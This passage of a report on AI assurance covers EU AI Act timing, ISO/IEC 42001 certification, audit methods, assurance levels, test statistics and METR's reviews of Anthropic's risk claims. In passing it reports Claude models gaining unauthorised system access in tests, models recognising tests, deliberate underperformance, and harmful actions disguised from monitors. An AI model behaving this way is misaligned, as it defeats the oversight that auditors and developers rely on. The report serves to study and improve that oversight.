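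Legislators justified the delay by arguing that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. Member states were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. A start in August 2026 would have forced every provider to interpret the essential requirements alone and defend its reading with its own evidence, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Makers of biometric systems would have had to use a notified body while the national arrangements for such bodies were incomplete.

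However, the draft of EN 18286 notes that lawmakers write essential requirements so that conformity can be assessed "even in the absence of harmonized standards". Providers of most Annex III systems do the assessment themselves, so a shortage of notified bodies was no obstacle for those systems. The delay leaves people such as job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another sixteen months.

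The delay also has critics who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time while leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. By contrast, civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

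Companies that will have to comply with the Act help to write the standards, which gives them an incentive to delay the standards if that postpones their duties. The Commission originally proposed to tie the starting date to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline, which would have strengthened this incentive. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready, unless the legislators change the law again.

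EN 18286 took about a year to get from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the Annex III duties begin under the new dates, though skipping the formal vote could save some months. Providers also need time to put a standard into practice. The Commission's proposed law on standard-setting would make the process faster, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), but it is unlikely to help with drafts that are already late.

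### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied since August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Providers can instead show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover general-purpose models broadly, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones.

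A provider that signs the Code can use it as evidence of compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission treats the Code as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity, so if the Commission doubts that a signatory has met its legal duties, it does not start by assuming that the company has complied.

The Code requires more outside checking than the Act does for most high-risk systems. Signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified, independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk. For example, a developer that has assessed whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon would also need outsiders to test for that danger. The evaluators test the model rather than audit the company, so they need not examine how the developer decided to release the model.

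The Code lets a developer omit the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the Code's full process. This spares the developer from repeating expensive tests for a minor variant, but the developer initially makes the comparison itself. The second is when the developer searched early for outside evaluators and found nobody qualified. An adequate search could be, for example, a public call lasting 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. How often outsiders test models therefore depends partly on how many qualified evaluators exist, and a company that sets very demanding qualifications will find fewer of them.

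The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance that risk management is sound. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis mainly of this measure and includes a detailed checklist for carrying it out. Its publication more than a year after the Code appeared suggests that companies still needed help interpreting the Code.

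About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers had signed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance another way.

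The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents, as Uuk reports.

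## How certification works and what a certificate proves

A company that wants a certificate for its AI management system applies to a certifier, usually a private firm. All certifiers of management systems follow a general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying against ISO/IEC 42001. India's accreditor, NABCB, vets certifiers with its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that reproduces the clauses of both documents.

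### From application to certificate

The applicant first chooses a scope, the part of its work that the certificate will cover. The scope can be as small as a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks of the AI system. A scope that covers the chest X-ray software must therefore also cover the team that labels the X-ray images.

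*Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), a guide from the British certifier ISOQAR, recommends a scope statement that names the company's role, its activity and the version of its statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has chosen. One of its model scope statements covers a single cloud platform that only certain sales and marketing managers use. A company may advertise such a certificate but must not imply that it covers anything else.

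The certifier then works out how many days its auditors need, starting from the number of people who work on AI within the scope. This number includes contractors, and part-time staff are counted in proportion to their hours. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives starting figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. A "producer" here is a company responsible for a system's whole life cycle, from design to release.

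| People working on AI | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 6 days | 11.5 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, adjusts the starting figure by a percentage for complex systems, sensitive uses, regulated sectors and reliance on outside suppliers. If the X-ray company is a producer with 40 people working on AI, its starting figure is 8.5 days. If the certifier adds 20 per cent because the product is medical, the audit would take 10.2 days.

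The time per person falls quickly as a company grows, from half a day for a team of ten (five days in total) to about 36 minutes for a company of 175 (13 days in total). The starting figure also does not depend on the number of users. A team of ten starts with five days whether its model serves millions of people or one clinic, and only the adjustments can account for the difference.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the company's policies, risk assessment and statement of applicability, talk to senior managers, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. Stage 1 usually takes two days, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a guide from LRQA, another certifier. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company intends to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot judge the management system without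 it, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access.

One aim of stage 2, in the words of ISO/IEC 42006, is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". Auditors interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. At the X-ray company, they might pick ten of last year's software updates and ask for the test results and the name of the person who approved each one. They would also check that the company's pass mark for those tests fits its own risk assessment, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with.

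LRQA warns clients that a sample can miss problems. If a company made 100 updates and skipped tests on five, auditors who picked ten updates at random would miss all five about 58 per cent of the time.

When auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity. LRQA classes it as major if part of the management system is missing or has broken down, or if the evidence raises significant doubt that the company can meet its objectives or its legal duties. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not yet done significant damage. Failing to ever assess the X-ray tool's impact on patients would probably be major, while a missing signature on one update would be minor. The company has to find the cause and propose a remedy. The auditors may not suggest either, because they would then have to judge their own advice at the next visit.

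Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity. If the certifier cannot verify this within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the company needs only an acceptable plan to correct it, so a company can be certified while known weaknesses remain. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision.

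### Surveillance and renewal

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier must audit the company again at least once every calendar year, and one certifier, LRQA, normally visits every six months. These surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always include complaints, internal audits, earlier nonconformities and any changes. In the third year, a recertification audit covers the whole system again.

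If the company refuses these visits, or persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, the certifier must suspend the certificate. A suspension rarely lasts more than six months. If the company does not solve the problem by the certifier's deadline, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

Yearly visits suit procedures better than AI models, because procedures change slowly. A certified company must promptly report anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard. The rule's examples include new owners, new key managers and major changes to processes, but not a new model. A developer that replaces its model three times a year can probably keep the same certificate if it follows its procedures each time. The AIQI Consortium acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep performance consistent when a company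 retrains a model.

### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing. The team must collectively understand machine learning, software development and the client's line of business. An auditor with a year's experience of AI can trace a hazard to its test record, but may struggle to judge whether the test was well designed. The certifier can send technical experts to advise the team, but they are not allowed to act as auditors.

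The certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work. It must carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. The client still pays the certifier, and these rules do not remove that conflict of interest.

Accreditors check that certifiers follow the rules by examining their procedures and their staff's competence, and may send assessors to observe an audit. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) ran a pilot programme before accrediting BSI, its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 (BMTA, *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification*, 2026). In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had already accredited Schellman, which certified Anthropic in January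 2025. By March 2026, BSI held accreditation from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch accreditor RvA (BSI, 2026).

The accreditor checks that the certifier's auditors are competent, but does not audit the AI company again. Without accreditation, a buyer has only the certifier's word for that competence. In a press release carried in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers of AI audits. BSI competes with those providers, so it has an interest in the warning, but buyers can easily look up the accreditor on the certificate. A certifier must also normally confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks.

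### What a developer's certificate covers

In March 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat", two assistants for office work. Mastermind, a certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued the certificate. It proves nothing about Microsoft's other AI services.

Even for these two products, the certificate attests only to how Microsoft manages them. A customer can reasonably conclude that Microsoft has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and follows up complaints. The certificate does not show how often Copilot misstates a figure in a spreadsheet or invents a source, because the standard does not require Microsoft to measure this. Under the rules for certifiers, a company may not put the certification mark on a product, and the certificate must state that it does not authorise the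 labelling of products, processes or services. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

Companies often overstate what their certificates prove. Anthropic (2025) called its certificate "independent validation" of its framework for managing risk, and listed rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended as a key element. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a process for such tests, but not that its models pass them. Anthropic and Microsoft also received their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was final, so their certifiers worked without the finished rules on AI expertise and audit time.

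Buyers should also check which standard a certificate refers to. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* announces an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. This information-security certificate is evidence of how OpenAI protects customers' data, not of whether ChatGPT's answers are right. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of the audits covering each product, does not list ISO/IEC 42001.

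### Schemes that examine the product

Some schemes certify an AI product instead of the organisation behind it. According to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, a product certifier can use the organisation's existing management-system certificate to avoid repeating checks. ISO published the finished standard six months after the draft.

The engineering association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, a scheme that assesses a particular AI product or service against ethical criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor authorised by IEEE examines the product and the maker's evidence, and IEEE then decides whether to certify it. An assessor of the X-ray software might ask whether the company had checked if it performs differently for men and women. Assessing the product comes closer to what a hospital needs to know than checking the company's procedures, but reliability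 is not one of the scheme's main subjects.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, deals with reliability directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines certification with insurance, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Under reliability, outside testers check whether an agent makes up answers or uses its software tools in unsafe ways. For example, they might ask a customer-service agent about a refund policy that does not exist, or try to make it issue a refund without permission. An independent auditor also reviews the company's safeguards. The certificate lasts a year, and the testers repeat the technical tests at least every three months.

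Quarterly testing can reveal a fault that a new model introduced, which a yearly audit of procedures could easily miss. But an agent can change the day after a test, and whether it passes depends on which questions and attacks the testers chose. To estimate how often the agent will fail, a buyer would still need the test results and some idea of how closely the tests resemble the buyer's own use.

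### Whether certified companies behave differently

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies of its effects, but researchers have studied older management standards for decades. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,700 American facilities subject to air-pollution law, some of which had joined ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Facilities that care more about the environment may be more likely to join, so the study used a statistical model that allowed for this. It found that joining improved compliance with the law. ISO 14001 sets no limits on emissions, so this is evidence that a standard for procedures can improve results it does not prescribe.

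The findings for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, are more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted the standard with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales and employment. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Certification may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers could match companies only on characteristics they could observe. Better-run companies may have been more likely both to seek a certificate and to survive. The study also did not measure whether the companies' products became more reliable.

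These averages include companies that hold a certificate but largely ignore the standard in daily work, a practice researchers call decoupling. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities with ISO 14001 certificates varied in how well they had put the standard into practice. Those that had implemented it well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly, though their certificates alone would not have revealed the difference.

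Customers can influence how seriously a company takes its certificate. In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed Chinese companies certified to the ISO 9000 family of quality standards, which includes ISO 9001. They found that companies followed the standard more closely when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish lapses. A hospital that asks the X-ray company for its latest internal audit may therefore get more from the certificate than one that only files a copy.

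The results probably carry over to AI where failures come from poor organisation, such as an untested update or an unread complaint. They are weaker evidence about failures that even a well-run company cannot yet predict or prevent, such as a chatbot inventing a source. A factory can usually measure its emissions, and better procedures help it stay within a known limit, but an AI developer may follow every procedure and still not know how its model will respond to an unfamiliar request.

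It will also be harder to find out whether AI certificates work. Potoski and Prakash could use government compliance records, which covered both certified and uncertified facilities. A similar study of AI would need comparable records of failures at both kinds of company. Otherwise, certified companies might appear less reliable only because they record more of their failures.

### The PIP breast implants

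The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed how badly management-system certification can fail when a manufacturer cheats. EU law required a notified body to assess the quality system and design documents for silicone implants, and PIP chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The approved design specified a medical-grade gel, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

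TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. Its auditors examined the quality system, but they did not inspect PIP's business records or have any implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

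The case reached the EU Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The Court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages from them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim that June. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

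As the EU Court interpreted the rules, a certifier could meet its obligations for years without examining an implant, as long as nothing aroused suspicion. PIP controlled most of what the auditors saw, so it could prevent suspicion. The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test product samples. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers allow unannounced visits, for instance to investigate a complaint, but don't make them routine or require the certifier to test a model. A comparable safeguard for AI would require the certifier to test the version that customers are using, chosen without notice, instead of relying on the developer's test records.

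## How an AI audit is carried out and how sure it can be

A management-system certifier mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedures. An auditor can also check whether the company's claims about its AI are true. Outsiders can rely more on the auditor's findings when the auditor saw more of the evidence directly and took less on trust.

### From claim to report

Suppose a company sells software that summarises patient records and claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries leave out a drug allergy noted in the record. The auditor first has to make this claim precise enough to test by specifying which version of the software and what kinds of records it covers, and which settings the hospital uses.

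Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. On the gravest risks, such as loss of control, companies rarely make structured claims that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

The auditor next sets the criteria. For the summaries, this means deciding whether "reacts badly to penicillin" counts as a noted allergy, and whether a summary fails if it names the drug but not the reaction. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and register them before seeing any results, so that nobody can change the pass mark afterwards. They acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI.

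The auditor then gathers evidence from documents, interviews, logs and tests, and uses each to check the others. If a release checklist records that doctors reviewed 2,000 summaries, the auditor can ask the doctors about these reviews and look for them in the log. An interview may reveal that the team reran a failed test until the software passed. The auditor can also repeat some of the company's tests and add new ones the developers have never seen.

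An auditor who sees only some of the logs can reach the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The search found three. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which staff noticed only in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, which turned up no other case as serious. An auditor relying on that result would still need to know how often Claude overlooks such cases.

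The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria and reaches a finding. The evidence may support the claim, contradict it or be too thin to settle it. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as auditors do in other fields.

Before the report is final, the company can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed. For example, it might show that three of five apparent omissions involved allergies that a doctor had since deleted from the record. But asking the auditor to call the other two "minor" would be an attempt to influence the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. They also want any remaining disputes to go to arbitration.

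METR has dealt with this problem by publishing two versions of a review. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer, and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic planned changes to its report, so METR also wrote an updated review, but it recommended that people read the original. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly on the basis of its own later tests of the model, because it considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. An audit report should therefore state separately whether a company's claim about its AI is right and whether the company has shown it to be right.

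Brundage and colleagues want the final report to state its scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions with the reasons for them, and recommendations. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public could receive a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. For the patient summaries, a useful public report would let a hospital see which software version the auditor tested and whether the test records resembled its own.

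### Organisation, model and application

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the organisation that develops a model, a model audit examines the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on it. In the hospital example, a governance auditor might ask who can stop a faulty release. A model auditor might measure how often the underlying language model leaves out facts from long texts. An application auditor would test the finished product with the hospital's own record system. Mökander and colleagues want each kind of audit to inform the others.

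Auditors go wrong when they judge the whole by one part, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer may tightly control its best-known product while its staff use an internal model with far broader permissions. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole. The language model in the example might summarise perfectly, while the record system cuts off long files, so the allergy never reaches the model.

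Aircraft makers have long known about this kind of fault. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed how the control software worked with the rest of the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots lacked training to counter the resulting errors. Aerospace audits normally require independent outside auditors, a traceable process based on a standard, and tests at the level where a fault would arise, which for a fault in the whole system means testing the whole system.

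Davis and colleagues looked for comparable audits of AI. They searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that dealt with how parts of an AI system work together or with their surroundings. Of these, 65.5 per cent proposed an auditing method without applying an existing one. The documents contained more than 28 approaches, from scorecards to software plug-ins, and covered 33 qualities for an auditor to assess. Fewer than 5 per cent cited a standard. Two auditors examining the same hospital product could therefore easily choose different methods, measure different qualities and reach results that could not be compared.

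The review covers published English-language work up to 2024 and excludes ISO and IEEE standards, so it contains little about private audits or recent practice. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems together made up only 29.3 per cent of the corpus, although companies now build many products on them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how much the auditors verify for themselves:

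| Level | Scope and duration | Main access | What auditors take on trust | Example of a possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system, usually over a few weeks | Use of several versions through a programming interface, selected internal information, key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
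| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, over months | Partial access to the systems' workings, decision records, samples of logs, staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | In principle all company activities, over several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
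| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously, on the assumption that it may cheat | Inspection of hardware, training data and sites at short notice, by several independent teams | That nobody has compromised the hardware supply or invented a wholly new way to evade checks | The company has kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to evade it |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditors would probably not notice if staff ignored a well-written policy. At AAL-2, they could notice this in the areas they sampled, and could also catch a company that reported only its best test results. Neither level would reliably expose a company that set out to deceive its auditors for years, as PIP did.

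In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought that large investments might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. One obstacle is that auditors cannot yet reliably account for all of a company's computing power, so they could miss a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but stressed that these figures are very uncertain.

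METR's pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 came close to AAL-1. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days and could read the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic gave it. Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary beyond correcting factual errors, but METR approved the final text.

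Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), that it has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, which is more than AAL-1 calls for. Whether the work amounts to AAL-2 also depends on how much of the company METR examines and whether it can verify what staff tell it.

### What a clean test record proves

At any of these levels, an auditor who tests a system needs to know how much a good result proves. Suppose the patient-record software fails each trial with probability *p*, and that one trial does not affect another. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100, the software passes 100 trials in a row about 37 per cent of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

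When a system completes *n* trials without a failure, auditors commonly calculate a 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate. This bound is the failure rate *p* at which the system would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, *p* is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 1 in 100 after 300 trials without a failure, and about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000.

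To support the company's claim of fewer than 1 omission in 10,000 summaries, the auditor would therefore need about 30,000 trials with no omissions. If one omission turned up, the auditor would need about 47,000 trials in all. The true rate could be far below 1 in 10,000, but the tests alone would not establish that. If hospitals produced a million summaries a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean that 100 patients a day had an allergy missing from their summary.

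Someone also has to judge each summary. A doctor who spent two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours to judge 30,000 summaries. A second AI system could do the work faster but might miss some omissions. If it detected only 80 per cent of them, the auditor would need 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000, because a fifth of the failures would look like successes.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose an auditor writes 300 patient records and rewords each one 100 times. If rewording a record never changes whether the software fails on it, the 30,000 trials provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. An auditor should therefore report the number of distinct cases as well as the total number of trials.

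Direct testing soon becomes impractical for the worst harms. To show that a system causes a disaster less than once in a billion uses, an auditor would need about three billion trials without one. Auditors have to rely on other evidence for such claims, for instance that the system lacks the ability to cause the disaster or that a separate safeguard would stop it.

### Why a good test result may not hold in use

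The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the software never omits an allergy from a typed record but does so in 1 per cent of scanned handwritten ones. If handwritten records make up 1 in 1,000 test cases, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the software has about a 74 per cent chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. In a hospital where a fifth of the records are handwritten, the same software would omit an allergy in 1 of every 500 summaries, which is 20 times the rate the test seemed to rule out.

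Attackers make the problem worse because they search for inputs that make a system fail, then reuse them. A skilled attacker may find in an afternoon a failure that random testing would produce once in a million trials. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test safeguards under strong attack, since results from ordinary use are weak evidence of how well safeguards withstand deliberate misuse.

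An update can make an audit result out of date, as it can for any AI test. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a looser filter or a new tool can change a system's behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. If the company changed the software every week, repeating the full test each time would take more than 1.5 million trials a year. In practice auditors must argue that some earlier results still apply, which is weaker evidence than a new test.

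Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials then show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, so the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Auditors seldom know what share of tests a model recognises, so they cannot simply correct for it.

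This problem has already affected reviews of real models. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, it disagreed mainly about the tests of the model's intentions, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. An auditor who saw only the scores would then conclude that the model was harmless because it lacked those abilities.

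### What continuous monitoring adds

Monitoring deals with some of these problems because it checks the current version on real cases. Suppose the patient-record software normally omits an allergy in 1 of 10,000 summaries, and reviewers check 5,000 summaries a day. They would expect to find one omission about every two days. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 1,000, they would expect five a day. If they raised an alarm whenever they found three or more omissions in a day, they would detect the change on the first day about 88 per cent of the time, and would have a false alarm roughly once every 70 days.

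The reviewers would detect the fault only after it had affected patients. At a million summaries a day, about 1,000 would omit an allergy on the first day. Monitoring limits how long a new fault lasts, but the company still needs to test each update before release. Monitors also find only what they can recognise. A doctor can compare a summary with the record, but a harmful action that a model has disguised may look normal in the log.

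Like Bisconti and Galisai, Brundage and colleagues would combine continuous monitoring with periodic checks and extra reviews after major changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, only once or twice a year. Each certificate would state the version and settings it depends on, and a major change would suspend or downgrade it until an auditor had reviewed the system again. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as major, and a threshold set too low would leave developers permanently under review.

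### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims

A review METR published in October 2026 shows how these limits affect a real conclusion. It dealt with misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

Anthropic divided the argument into eight claims. The first was that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities. Three concerned the models' inclinations, including one that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Two concerned safeguards such as monitoring, which Anthropic considered likely, or in one case somewhat likely, to prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. The remaining two were that Anthropic had considered the relevant threats well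 enough and that the risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They therefore relied on Anthropic's own account of its tests and safeguards, which is less direct evidence than an AAL-1 audit would normally provide.

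The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

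An audit conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model, and it becomes harder to test as models improve. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still made poor choices on an open-ended research task, and METR judged that it was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgement on its tests, background trends and information from Anthropic.

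Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and method that did not affect the review's conclusions. The published text is critical, which is somewhat reassuring, but readers have to take the reviewers' word that nothing important changed.

METR had much deeper access for its next review, which covered the same report's section on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold in July, and that the company's report had understated how much its research was accelerating. Outsiders cannot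 fully check METR's reasoning about that acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

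## What auditors need to see and what companies publish

An AI company can be open by publishing information, releasing a model's weights, or giving an auditor confidential access. Many companies do only one of these.

### Publication, open weights and confidential access

Anyone can check published information against other documents and with simple arithmetic. Suppose the maker of the software that summarises patient records reports 2,000 tests without an omitted allergy. A reader could work out that 2,000 tests are far too few to support a claim of fewer than 1 omission in 10,000. But the reader could not tell whether the company ran the tests, or whether it left out a batch with worse results.

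Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, test it as often as they like and study its internal workings. The company cannot change a downloaded copy, so two laboratories can be sure they are testing the same model. However, the weights contain no readable record of the training data, the tests the model failed or the reasons for releasing it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

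Confidential access lets an auditor use material that a company has not made public to check, for example, whether it ran the tests it describes. Everyone else then has to trust the auditor's account.

### What auditors can find at each level of access

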